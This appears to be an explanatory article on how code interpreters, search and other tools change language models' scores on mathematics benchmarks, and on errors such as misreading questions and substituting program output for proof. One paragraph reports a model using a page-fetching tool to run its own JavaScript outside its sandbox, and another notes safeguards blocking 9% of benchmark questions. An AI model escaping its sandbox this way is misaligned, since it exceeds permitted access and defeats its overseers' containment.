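Small open models trained to use Python scored 14 to 28 points higher on AIME 2024 than comparable text-only models. For the strongest models, most of the evidence comes from their developers, who often publish scores with and without tools. In these reports, "with tools" can mean a Python interpreter alone, an interpreter and image-cropping software, or code and web search. Many of the published gains therefore don't show how much running code helps with mathematics.

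### AIME scores near 100%

OpenAI (2025) used reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini to decide when to use a tool. With a Python interpreter, o4-mini scored 99.5% pass@1 on AIME 2025 and o3 scored 98.4%. A majority vote over eight answers gave both models a perfect score.

OpenAI notes that a computer makes the exam meaningfully easier and that these results "should not be compared to the performance of models without tool access". If only one of two models has Python, a difference between their scores may come from the tool. Measuring what Python adds requires testing the same model with and without it.

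In *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, a review of xAI's model, Epoch AI objects to scores obtained with Python on AIME and HMMT, another mathematics competition, because contestants are meant to work by hand. A computer can change what a problem tests. Solving the earlier problem about four-digit numbers and multiples of 7 by hand takes an argument about remainders, but a program can try all 9,000 four-digit numbers.

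When models can use Python, their AIME scores also hardly differ. OpenAI reports that, with tools, its open model gpt-oss-120b scored 97.9% on AIME 2025 and the much smaller gpt-oss-20b scored 98.7%. Those two scores and the scores of o3 and o4-mini are all within 1.6 points of one another, about half a problem on a 30-problem test. The four models differed more on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where they scored between 71.5% and 83.3% without tools and gpt-oss-20b came last.

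In its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called AIME "saturated", meaning that the best models score too close to 100% for their scores to distinguish them. AIME is therefore also a poor measure of how much tools help these models. A model that scores 97% without tools can gain at most 3 points from Python, or about one problem in 30, even if Python helps it more on harder problems. AIME can still measure the gain for smaller models such as Qwen3-8B, whose text-only scores are far from 100%.

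Anthropic instead used the USA Mathematical Olympiad, the proof-based next stage of the same competition series. Mythos Preview scored 97.6% on it without tools.

### Scores from 2026

Humanity's Last Exam leaves more room for improvement. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that developers reported, with the date of each report.

| Test and model | Date | Without tools | With tools | Gain (points) |
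|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Humanity's Last Exam** | | | | |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 40.0 | 53.1 | 13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | 39.8 | 52.1 | 12.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 44.4 | 51.4 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, preview | August 2026 | 37.7 | 48.2 | 10.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | August 2026 | 42.7 | 60.0 | 17.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | August 2026 | 40.5 | 54.7 | 14.2 |
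| Kimi K3 | August 2026 | 43.5 | 56.0 | 12.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | August 2026 | 49.8 | 57.9 | 8.1 |
| Claude Fable 5, with fallback | August 2026 | 53.3 | 63.0 | 9.7 |
| **ArXivMath** | | | | |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 91.3 | 93.9 | 2.6 |

The April scores are from Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview. Its figures for other companies' models come from those companies' reports or from public leaderboards. The August scores are from DeepSeek's model card and also appear in Interfaze's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*. The ArXivMath scores are from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards.

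"With fallback" means Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5's safeguards blocked. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam in independent testing. The scores in Fable 5's row of the table therefore partly reflect Opus 4.8's answers.

Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares this with 65.6% for Fable 5.1, 67.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, all with tools. The comparison has no text-only scores, so Fable 5.2's 8.6-point lead over Fable 5.1 could come from better reasoning, better use of tools or both.

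### Web search, code and longer attempts

On Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview web search, web page fetching, and code execution, and let it call tools from within its programs. Together, these raised its score by 7.9 points. The exam also covers subjects other than mathematics, so finding an obscure fact about a manuscript or a species through search raises the score just as solving an equation with Python does.

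Some of the gain may also come from letting the version with tools work for longer. Anthropic let it use up to 3 million tokens, with software condensing the earlier text every 50,000 tokens to make room for more, and describes this setup only for the run with tools. The later tests of Fable 5.1 are a fairer comparison because the limit was 1 million tokens both with and without tools.

Extra computation can raise scores a great deal. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent solved 27% of the problems in the three easier tiers of FrontierMath with one attempt, and 49% at least once in 16 attempts. The second measure, pass@16, is more generous than one long attempt, but the 22-point rise is larger than any gain from tools in the table. A fair test of tools therefore needs the same token limit with and without them.

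Models with web search can also find leaked answers to the exam. Anthropic blocks sites known to discuss the exam and has another model read every transcript. An answer is marked wrong if that model confirms it came from such a source. OpenAI described similar precautions in 2025 and noted that most of the answers it rejected were to problems whose exact solutions were on several websites unrelated to the exam. The measured benefit of tools will be too high if leaks are missed, and too low if rejected answers include ones the model would have reached without the leak.

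Searching can also be hard to separate from running code. In internal tests, Anthropic found that a model could use its page-fetching tool to run code. The tool accepted any web address, so the model could construct one that sent its own JavaScript to a public website, which would run it. This code ran outside the closed-off environment Anthropic had provided. For the Fable 5.1 tests, Anthropic therefore restricted the tool to addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, such as search results. An experiment that gives a model search but no code would need a similar restriction.

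### Whether stronger models gain less

On Humanity's Last Exam, the three models with the highest text-only scores gained between 7.9 and 9.7 points. Most of the weaker models gained more than 10. This might suggest that stronger models need tools less, but they also have fewer wrong answers left to correct. A measure that allows for this is the share of wrong answers that tools remove, after subtracting any new mistakes:

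share removed = (score with tools − score without) / (100 − score without)

Tools removed about 18% of Mythos Preview's wrong answers (7.9 / 43.2) and about 22% of Claude Opus 4.6's (13.1 / 60.0). These shares are similar, but Opus 4.6, the older model, gained two thirds more points. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the lowest share in the table, at 13%, although its text-only score is in the middle of the range.

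How well a model uses its tools also seems to matter. DeepSeek's V4-Pro-0813 has the same structure as the preview version, but the company says it is much better at acting as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps with tools. The text-only score rose from 37.7% to 42.7%, and the score with tools rose from 48.2% to 60.0%. Tools removed 17% of the preview version's wrong answers and 30% of the newer version's. The two versions may have had different tools or token limits, which would affect the comparison.

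### A small gain on research mathematics

ArXivMath tests more directly what tools add in mathematics. Each month, the MathArena project turns results from the abstracts of new mathematics papers into problems with definite answers. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 four times on each of the 49 problems from June 2026, both with and without tools. The model answered correctly in 179 of 196 attempts without tools and 184 of 196 with them.

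This difference of five answers is too small to show that tools helped. It could come from one problem that the model never solved without tools and always solved with them, plus one more correct answer elsewhere. The result does show that Mythos 5.1 can answer most of these research-level questions without tools.

Anthropic does not say which tools the model had in this test. If they included web search, the model could have found the abstract containing the answer. The model may also have seen some of the abstracts in training, since its training data runs to June 2026. Anthropic did not check for this. Such exposure would raise the text-only score and leave less room for tools to improve it.

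### FrontierMath always allows Python

Every score from Epoch AI's standard FrontierMath test is a score with Python. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the arrangement, which Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* also uses for the easier problems:

- The model can reason in text and run Python as often as it likes within a limit of 1,000,000 tokens. At 660,000 tokens, it has to submit an answer.
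- Each program can run for up to 30 seconds and starts afresh, with no access to values from earlier programs.
- Python's standard library is available, along with libraries for algebra, numerical work, networks and finite fields. The prompt offers no web search.
- The model submits its answer as a Python function, which can also run for up to 30 seconds.

FrontierMath's time limit rules out long brute-force searches, so the model often has to simplify a problem before a program can solve it in time. But there is no matching text-only test, so a high score does not show how much the programs contributed.

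A text-only version of the test would need to remove the Python tool and also accept only a finished value. If it still accepted functions, the model could submit one that does the last calculation, and the marking software would run it, much as in PAL.

FrontierMath offers a rare comparison between different kinds of tools. In 2025, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* tested OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro twice, once in its web app with search and code execution, and once in the standard setup. The model solved six of the 48 problems (13%) each time. Each run solved two problems that the other did not, for a total of eight.

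Epoch AI had reason to expect search to help, because some FrontierMath problems require adapting fairly obscure knowledge. But the model solved only six problems in each run, so even a substantial benefit could have gone unnoticed. The web app also used a different prompt, and some of the problems had faults. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. GPT-5 Pro is now an old model, so its 13% doesn't show what current models can do.

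### Code without web search

In some chart-reading tests, models have a code environment, but the listed tools don't include web search. One such test, Chartography, has 100 questions about specialised charts such as contour maps and wind roses. Anthropic gave its models the image file, standard software libraries and an image-cropping tool.

| Model | Without tools (%) | With image tools (%) | Gain (points) |
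|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.6 | 83.0 | 53.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.6 | 84.2 | 47.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6 | 86.2 | 43.6 |

These gains are several times as large as those on Humanity's Last Exam, even with this narrower set of tools. A program can enlarge part of a chart or measure the position of a line, which gives the model information it could not read reliably from the whole image. Most mathematics problems are written in text that the model already has in full, so these results can't be used to estimate how much code helps with mathematics.

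The scores do show that a newer model can achieve without tools much of what an older one needed them for. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 scored 73.4% on Chartography without tools. The same comparison gives Fable 5.1 a score of 44.8%, about two points higher than in September, so differences of a few points between reports may not mean much.

### The comparison that is missing

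To measure how much code helps current models with mathematics, researchers would need to test one model on the same problems, with the same token limit, in four ways: without tools, with Python only, with web search only, and with both. They could use Humanity's Last Exam for this if developers reported scores on its mathematics questions separately.

Koplow and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol with and without code and found a large gain, but on a puzzle that consists mostly of repeated checking. The gain on ordinary hard problems could be much smaller, as the ArXivMath scores suggest.

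ArXivMath has too few problems to measure a small gain. Suppose that Python changes whether the model is right on 6% of problems, for a net gain of 2.5 points. If the model attempts each problem once with Python and once without, it would take about 370 problems for that gain to exceed the 95% margin of error.

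## When the program runs but answers the wrong question

A code interpreter runs a program exactly as written, but it receives only the program, so it cannot check whether the program fits the question. The answer therefore depends on the translation step, in which the model turns a question in ordinary language into a program. In the bakery problem, one wrong sign makes Python return 62 loaves instead of 74, with no error message. Running code removes arithmetic mistakes, so translation errors make up a larger share of the mistakes that remain.

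### One flower bed, three answers

*Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) discusses a problem about a flower bed 111 feet long. Each flower is 12 inches wide, and Pat "needs to leave 1.5 feet between every plant". She already owns 17 flowers, and more cost $6 each. The question is how much she will spend to fill the bed.

If the 1.5 feet is empty space between the edges of neighbouring plants, each plant and its gap take up 2.5 feet. In Python, `//` divides and rounds down:

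```python
plants = 111 // (1 + 1.5)    # 44
cost = (plants - 17) * 6     # 162
```

If the 1.5 feet runs from the centre of one plant to the centre of the next, the program is different:

```python
plants = 111 // 1.5          # 74
cost = (plants - 17) * 6     # 342
```

Both programs run. The official answer is 342, but Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, answered about 162 every time, whether it worked in text or wrote code. The problem is ambiguous, and its wording supports the model's reading at least as well as the official one. Kutakh first attributes the mismatch to a failure of understanding, but later asks whether the question is ambiguous.

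The first program is slightly wrong even if we accept its interpretation of the problem, because the last plant needs no gap after it. The bed fits 45 plants and 44 gaps, which fill exactly 45 + 66 = 111 feet, so the cost is $168. A Python program could return any of these three answers without raising an error.

### Wrong equations and wrong figures

A model can also misread a question that has only one sensible meaning. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *RM-PoT*, give an example in which a shop takes 22% off the price of an item. A customer uses a $20 coupon on the reduced price and pays $1.90 more than half the original price. If x is the original price, the correct equation is

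0.78x − 20 = 0.5x + 1.90,

which gives about $78.2. The model's program took half of the reduced price instead:

0.78x − 20 = 0.39x + 1.90.

Python solved this equation correctly, but the result, 56.2, was the wrong answer to the problem. When the model worked in text, it set up the right equation but made mistakes in the algebra and the final division, and answered 20.741.

Translation errors are common in questions about financial reports, where the model has to find the right numbers before it can calculate. Chen and colleagues examined 198 numerical questions that program of thoughts (PoT) got wrong on TAT-QA, a set of questions about tables and text from such reports.

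| Cause | Share of failures (%) |
|---|---|
| Wrong values | 47 |
| Wrong logic | 33 |
| Both | 15 |
| Answer apparently correct after all | 5 |

Wrong values contributed to 62% of the failures and wrong logic to 48%. A wrong value is hard to notice in a program, because the formula and the variable names can both be right. If a model stores the 2018 revenue under the name `revenue_2019`, the line that calculates growth still looks correct. Python would also run the program without an error if the model had misremembered a fact.

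A program may also return a correct number that is not yet the answer. In Chen and colleagues' train problem, the model has to turn the program's 2.05 hours into a clock time, 1:03 p.m. If it took 2.05 hours to mean two hours and five minutes, it would answer 1:05. Examples in the prompt taught the model to signal when a result needed this extra step, but the model had to recognize those cases itself.

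### Irrelevant details

Word problems often contain numbers that the solver should ignore. Suppose Olivia has $8 left after buying her bagels, then picks up four muffins at $2 each but puts them back. A program that subtracts the price of the muffins returns 0 instead of 8, even though its arithmetic is correct.

Researchers first studied this weakness in models that reasoned in text. *GSM-SEM* (2026) describes an early test, GSM-IC, in which models used irrelevant sentences in their reasoning and became less accurate. The later GSM-Symbolic test turned GSM8K problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026) notes that one irrelevant clause lowered accuracy by up to 65% in a version of that test.

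Models that wrote programs still lost accuracy when the questions were altered. *GSM-Plus* (2024) made eight variations of each GSM8K test question, including one with a useless sentence on the same topic. According to Kutakh's summary of the results, accuracy fell by 11.8% with programs and 14.0% with chain of thought when the numbers changed. When the questions contained unnecessary information, accuracy fell more with programs (40.6% to 43.9%) than with chain of thought (31.8% to 39.4%).

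In *DAGGER*, Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (2026) found a similar disadvantage for programs in a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They added distracting details to Bangla versions of school problems from two collections, MGSM and MSVAMP. The details were quantities that belonged to other people, irrelevant properties of the same objects, or events that changed nothing, such as a cancelled purchase. They used GPT-4.1 to check that the answers had not changed, and a native speaker reviewed the problems.

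| Problems with distracting details | Chain of thought, correct (%) | PoT, correct (%) | PoT programs that ran (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | 64.9 | 56.0 | 94.8 |
| MSVAMP | 63.2 | 49.6 | 96.4 |

Crashes alone cannot explain the difference. About 39% of the MGSM programs and 47% of the MSVAMP programs ran but gave a wrong answer. Even if every program that failed to run had given the right answer, PoT would have scored 61.2% and 53.2%, still below chain of thought. But Al Nazi and colleagues do not report PoT scores for GPT-4.1 on the original problems, so some of the gap may come from translating Bangla into Python rather than from the distracting details.

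Long reasoning in text helps, but it does not remove the weakness either. The accuracy of the reasoning model Qwen3-8B on MGSM fell from 88.0% to 70.5% when the problems contained distracting details.

Qu and Gomes investigated where in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, an irrelevant clause causes errors. The model processes text through 80 layers, each of which revises its internal representation of the problem. Qu and Gomes selected problems that the model solved with a harmless extra clause but got wrong with a distracting one that contained the same numbers. Then, one layer at a time, they replaced the representation of the distracting version with that of the harmless version.

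This replacement fully restored the probability of the right answer up to layer 22, but had almost no effect by layer 36. The numbers for the calculation reached the place where the model writes its answer only at layer 40, so the distracting clause had led the model to the wrong operations before it began to calculate. Exact arithmetic cannot repair this error. Qu and Gomes tested the model only in text, but a model that writes a program also has to choose the operations first.

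### Changed names and numbers

Changing only the names and numbers affects recent models much less. Kutakh had Claude Haiku 4.5 solve 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems and their originals with chain of thought, with PAL, and by writing and running code one step at a time.

| Method | Original problems (%) | Changed problems (%) | Right on the original, wrong after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 97.9 | 96.6 | 18 |
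| PAL | 97.2 | 95.5 | 31 |
| Code in steps | 96.4 | 95.0 | 25 |

Code did slightly worse, but the differences in how often a change affected correctness were not statistically significant (p = 0.096). One template may also account for much of the gap between PAL and chain of thought. In it, Allan buys 60 cannolis and "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis". PAL failed on 9 of the 11 changed versions and chain of thought on 2, a difference of seven, compared with a difference of only 13 across all 1,000 problems. The wording is ambiguous here too, since the number of cannolis could mean the 60 Allan buys or the 100 he then has.

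Some errors on GSM-Symbolic are arithmetic errors, which code can correct. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) found in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* that the changed problems contain larger numbers than the originals. They retested 20 open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and only eight showed a statistically significant change in accuracy. With the original prompt, four of those eight were less accurate on problems with larger numbers. When the models wrote Python, this effect was no longer significant in any of them.

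### Error messages and majority votes

A model can use an error message to repair a program that crashes, but a program based on a misreading of the question usually runs. In one of Kutakh's problems, Mike gets two five-page letters a week from each of three pen pals and answers each letter with one of the same length, taking six minutes a page. He spends 3 × 2 × 5 × 6 = 180 minutes a week writing, or three hours. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote code in steps, it answered six hours on all eight attempts at the original problem, apparently because it counted the letters Mike received as well as the ones he wrote. The model saw the result of every step, but none showed that it had counted too many letters.

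A majority vote can correct a misreading that the model makes only occasionally. When Gao and colleagues took a vote over 40 programs for each GSM8K problem, PAL's accuracy rose from 72.0% to 80.4%. A vote over chains of thought from the same model reached 78.0%.

On TAT-QA, a vote over 40 programs raised PoT's accuracy only from 69.0% to 70.2%. Chen and colleagues examined 198 failures on this dataset, and nearly all involved wrong values or wrong logic. The small gain from voting suggests that the model tended to repeat the same error across programs, although Chen and colleagues did not check this directly.

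Voting favours whichever reading is most common among the samples. Suppose a question has two plausible readings, each with its own answer, and the samples are independent. If the model picks the intended reading 60% of the time, a vote over 41 samples is right about 90% of the time. If it picks the intended reading 40% of the time, the vote is right only about 10% of the time, compared with 40% for a single sample. For the flower bed, where the model always gave about 162, more samples would not have changed the answer.

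### Agreement between programs

In MathPrompter, the model writes several Python functions for the same problem, and software checks whether their results agree. Testing the functions on several sets of numbers makes it unlikely that two different formulas will match by chance. For example, a + b and a × b both give 4 when a and b are 2, but they give 8 and 15 when a is 3 and b is 5. Agreement is not evidence against a shared misreading, though, because two functions that both take half of the reduced price will agree for every price and every discount.

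In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) measured how often a program repeats an error from the model's reasoning. They gave three open reasoning models scheduling problems, logic puzzles and planning tasks, and told them to write a program to find the solution. The models often worked out a complete answer in text first, but in most cases the program searched for the answer afresh instead of copying it.

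For 84 such programs, the answer in the text was wrong. Of these, 27 returned the right answer, 37 returned the same wrong answer as the text, and 20 returned a different wrong answer. Comparing the two answers would therefore have missed 44% of the errors in the text. The wrong answers probably matched because the model misunderstood a condition in the same way in both the text and the program. Amonkar and colleagues also acknowledge that some programs may have reused part of the text's answer in a way their classification missed.

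Agreement between the text and the program is still useful evidence that an answer is right. The two gave the same answer in 1,027 of the 1,174 cases in which the program did its own search. If all the counts refer to the same set of replies, about 4% of answers were wrong when the two agreed, compared with 7% of all text answers.

Of the 1,791 programs that ran, 47 did no search and only printed an answer the model had already worked out, so running them checked nothing. Amonkar and colleagues replaced the values in a problem with placeholders and supplied the real values only when the program ran. This removed 97% of the models' advance solving without lowering accuracy. It makes the program do the search, but the program may still search under the wrong conditions.

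### Checking the answer against the question

Putting an answer back into the question can expose a wrong equation. In the discount problem, the program gave an original price of about $56.15. With 22% off, the item costs $43.80, and the customer pays $23.80 after the coupon. In the question, the customer pays half the original price plus $1.90, which would be $29.98, so the answer is wrong.

The check works only if it uses the correct reading of the question. If the model again takes half of the reduced price, it adds $1.90 to $21.90 and gets $23.80, which matches what the customer paid. The wrong answer passes because the model checked it against its own equation instead of the question.

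Self-verification by code, in which the model writes further programs to test its answer, has the same limit. These programs can find a faulty loop, a missing case or a solution that makes no sense, such as a negative price. Chen and colleagues report decent improvements over PoT from later methods in which the model evaluates its own programs.

Several checks can also repeat the same mistake. In Hwang and colleagues' counting problem, the model ran four extra programs to confirm its answer, 70. If it had overlooked the condition that the two integers must be different, the first program would have returned 74, and the four checks could have confirmed that answer too.

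A proof assistant, software that checks formal proofs, likewise cannot detect that a model has mistranslated the theorem it was meant to prove.

### Changing how the model reads the question

Rewording a question can change how the model interprets it. When Zhang and colleagues had the model rephrase the discount problem, its new program gave the right answer, 78.2. Both versions of the problem contain the words "original price", and they could not explain why only the rephrased one worked.

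Their method has the model write four versions of each question, samples 16 programs in total and takes a majority vote on their answers. They compared this with sampling 16 programs from a single reworded version, using GLM-4-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters.

| Test | One version (%) | Four versions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.2 | 80.4 |
| AQuA | 66.0 | 69.1 |
| SVAMP | 86.9 | 88.0 |

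The gains are small, and three points on AQuA is about eight questions. Rewording also made the model less accurate on some problems. The same model writes the reworded versions, so it can repeat a misreading in all of them.

To handle irrelevant details, Al Nazi and colleagues have the model mark every quantity as relevant or irrelevant before software does the calculation. The model writes the solution as a graph, with each quantity or operation as a node linked to the nodes it depends on, and the software computes only the nodes needed for the answer. With this format, GPT-4.1 scored 69.2% on the MGSM problems with distracting details and 65.2% on the MSVAMP ones, higher than it scored with chain of thought or PoT.

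To isolate the effect of the marks, Al Nazi and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, to write these graphs with and without the marks. On MSVAMP problems with distracting details, the marks raised accuracy from 60.4% to 65.4%. On the original problems, the difference was only 0.6 points. Unlike writing an ordinary program, marking each quantity requires the model to consider whether it matters, though the model can still mark one wrongly.

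Neither rewording nor marking would settle the flower-bed problem. A reworded version might specify "between the edges" or "between the centres", but nothing in the original question shows which is right. The model would have to ask Pat, or give both answers with the interpretation behind each.

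## Problems that ask for a proof

Some questions ask for a proof, an argument that a statement holds in every case it covers. If there are infinitely many cases, a program cannot try them all, even if the model understood the question and wrote correct code. Checking many cases does not prove the statement either. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39, so a program that tested only those 40 values would find no exception. But when n is 40, the value is 1,681, which is 41² and therefore not prime.

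Algebra finds the exception without any testing. Since 40² + 40 is 40 × 41, adding another 41 gives 41 × 41.

### What a computation can settle

A program can disprove a general statement by finding a single counterexample. Looking for one early can save a lot of work. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report that the contributors of a topology problem spent two to three hours trying to prove that an object they were studying always had a certain property. They then looked for a counterexample and found one immediately.

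A program can also prove a statement about finitely many cases by checking them all. In the earlier polygon problem, both numbers were at most 100, so testing 10,000 pairs covered every possibility. Sometimes a short argument reduces an infinite problem to a finite one. One competition problem asks for all sets of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third.

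Let n be the smallest of the six numbers. The third product is at most (n + 4)(n + 5), and the other two add up to at least n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2). A solution therefore requires

n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2) ≤ (n + 4)(n + 5).

This simplifies to (n − 6)(n + 3) ≤ 0, so n is at most 6. There are 15 ways to split six numbers into pairs, which leaves 6 × 15 = 90 cases for a program to check. Solutions exist when n is 1, 2 or 6, and the inequality rules out any others.

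*From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) describes how Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash handled this problem. The model worked through three of the 15 pairings with algebra, then used Python to search all 15 for values of n up to some limit. The search found the three correct sets, and the model wrote that this "strongly suggests these are the only solutions". The answer is right and would get full credit on a test that marks only final answers, but the model gave no reason why a larger n could not work.

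### Tool-induced myopia

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues use the term "tool-induced myopia" for cases where a model with a code interpreter narrows its reasoning to what a program can compute and treats the output as a substitute for an argument. The term does not cover using Python for exact calculations inside a complete argument.

To measure the effect, the researchers built PyMath, a set of 1,679 competition problems for which Python is useful but not sufficient. GPT-5 selected the problems from 3,472 candidates. Two of the researchers checked a sample, and both agreed with 76.2% of GPT-5's selections, so about a quarter of PyMath may not fit that description.

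Seven models then attempted 1,000 of the problems with and without a code interpreter. For problems with correct final answers, GPT-5 compared the two solutions and chose the one with fewer errors in logic, assumptions, strategy and arithmetic.

| Model | Correct, text only (%) | Correct, with Python (%) | Text-only solution preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 | 28.7 | 58.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 | 27.0 | 54.4 |
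| o4-mini | 45.1 | 64.4 | 49.0 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 | 71.9 | 56.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 | 25.1 | 52.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 | 45.7 | 54.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 | 40.5 | 41.3 |
| **Average** | 37.8 | 43.3 | 52.4 |

GPT-5 also counted how many steps of a reference solution were missing from each model's solution. The share of missing steps rose for all seven models, from an average of 46.2% without Python to 48.8% with it. With Python, most models made fewer arithmetic errors but more unsupported assumptions and unjustified leaps.

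Solutions with more tool calls generally did worse against the text-only solution to the same problem and left out more steps. The length and complexity of the code made no significant difference. Harder problems probably lead to more calls, though, so the calls may not have caused the weaker reasoning.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also read 70 solutions themselves, ten from each model, chosen because their automatic measures rated them as high-risk. All had correct answers, but GPT-5 had ranked the text-only version higher, a second model had flagged errors in the steps, and many reference steps were missing. They found tool-induced myopia in 54.3% of these solutions. This shows that the measures can find real cases, but the percentage doesn't estimate how common the fault is among all solutions.

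### How much worse the reasoning is

The average preference for text-only solutions, 52.4%, is close to an even split, and for two of the seven models the solutions written with Python were preferred. The result for o4-mini is practically a tie. GPT-5 clearly preferred the solutions that Claude Opus 4 wrote with Python, although Claude Opus 4 ran code on 99.8% of the problems, more than any other model.

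These two models also account for most of the improvement in accuracy. Python added 19.3 points for o4-mini and 12.5 for Claude Opus 4, but only 1.3 on average for the other five. GPT-5 did not judge these two models' reasoning to be worse overall with Python, so the results don't show that models simply trade good reasoning for more correct answers.

Some of the other differences may be due to chance. If GPT-5 compared only problems that both versions had solved, the result for GPT-4.1 comes from at most 246 comparisons. The margin of error is then about six points, which is more than the result's distance from 50%.

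GPT-5 is also a weak judge because it was one of the models being tested, yet it selected the problems, compared the solutions and counted the missing steps. The count of missing steps is biased too, because a complete computer check of a finite problem can validly replace several steps of the reference solution. The second model, which scores individual steps, gave solutions written with Python an average of 71.1%, against 76.7% for those written without it. But it also scored GPT-4.1-mini far above GPT-5, and Fatahi Bayat and colleagues note that such models are unreliable on long reasoning.

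The increase in missing steps is the most consistent result, appearing in every model, but it is small and may partly reflect which problems each version solved. If Python let a model answer some harder problems correctly, those solutions would count only in the average for the version with Python.

Lin and Xu found that Python helped even with problems poorly suited to a standard algorithm, but they counted only final answers. A numerical search can find the answer to an abstract problem without showing why it is right. That is enough for a problem that requires only a number, but not for one that requires a proof.

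Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. The first was an instruction to treat code and its results "only as helpful hints" and derive the solution mathematically. GPT-5 rated the resulting solutions above the usual ones in 52.7% of comparisons, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%.

The second was direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of replies to make one more likely and the other less likely. Both replies in a pair had the same results, but one gave the reasoning and the other relied on program output instead. Accuracy rose by only six problems in 1,000, to 27.6%. GPT-5 rated the trained model's solutions better in 58.2% of comparisons. The two measures of reasoning gave conflicting results: the share of missing steps improved, falling from 49.9% to 46.6%, but the score for individual steps worsened, falling from 85.9% to 83.3%.

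### First Proof

Every problem in PyMath and FrontierMath has a final answer. In First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, AI systems must instead write complete proofs of research results. The project's contributors have solved the problems but have not published the solutions, so a system cannot look them up.

In the second round, in June 2026, 30 experts reviewed 39 solutions from four systems. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems, and one system solved a problem on random processes with a new approach that impressed the referees.

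Referees often found that the solutions covered routine steps in great detail but passed over the hardest ones. Abouzaid and colleagues report that some solutions asserted that a key claim followed from "standard arguments", or cited papers that did not contain the result. One proof depended on a false claim, to which the referees found a counterexample. A model can therefore omit the crucial step even when it writes in ordinary prose and does not substitute program output for that step.

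The third round, in October 2026, tested five systems on ten new problems. First Proof (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven and that ProofCouncil, software that calls several models many times, solved nine. A system built on Kimi K3, an open model, solved none. If writing and citations are set aside, each problem was solved by at least one system.

ProofCouncil, which used GPT-6 Astra as one of its models, produced two more solutions than Astra alone but cost $1,888 instead of $36, more than 50 times as much. First Proof did not test the same system with and without a code interpreter, so these scores do not show how much running code contributed.

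Both systems solved two more problems than their counterparts had in June. *From Solvers to Research*, a 2026 survey, warns against combining the two rounds into one success rate, because the problems and the marking changed. In October, a wrong solution could lose marks, while a blank one scored zero. This discouraged systems from submitting wrong proofs that experts would have to read.

Checking the solutions was a large part of the work. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences quotes Abouzaid as saying that a main finding from June was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

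### Proof assistants

A proof assistant checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. The most widely used is Lean, which dates from 2013. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes it as a response to a "trust bottleneck", since no mathematician can personally check every result they rely on. Lean has a small core program, the kernel, that accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules. Freer and Subramanian explain in *Lean* (2026) that only this kernel has to be trusted. The proof can come from an unreliable source, such as a language model.

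A model can use Lean much as it uses Python. It writes part of a proof, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again. But Lean can check statements about infinitely many numbers, which a Python loop cannot. The following two lines are statements in Lean's language, where ℕ stands for the natural numbers:

```lean
∀ n : ℕ, n < 40 → Nat.Prime (n^2 + n + 41)
∀ n : ℕ, Nat.Prime (n^2 + n + 41)
```

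The first statement covers only the values from 0 to 39, so a proof can check them one by one. The second covers every natural number and is false. Lean will not accept any number of successful tests by a model as a proof of it.

Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) tests how well models use Lean on 100 problems from advanced undergraduate and graduate mathematics. Each model receives the problem in words and in Lean, and has 40 turns to search Lean's mathematics library, test code and submit a proof. In October 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and a specialised system called AlephProver scored 100%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, from February, scored 26%.

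All the models had access to Lean, so the test does not show how much Lean's feedback helped. Some low scores also have little to do with mathematical ability. DeepSeek V4 scored 16% mainly because it rarely submitted anything, although nearly all the proofs it did submit were correct.

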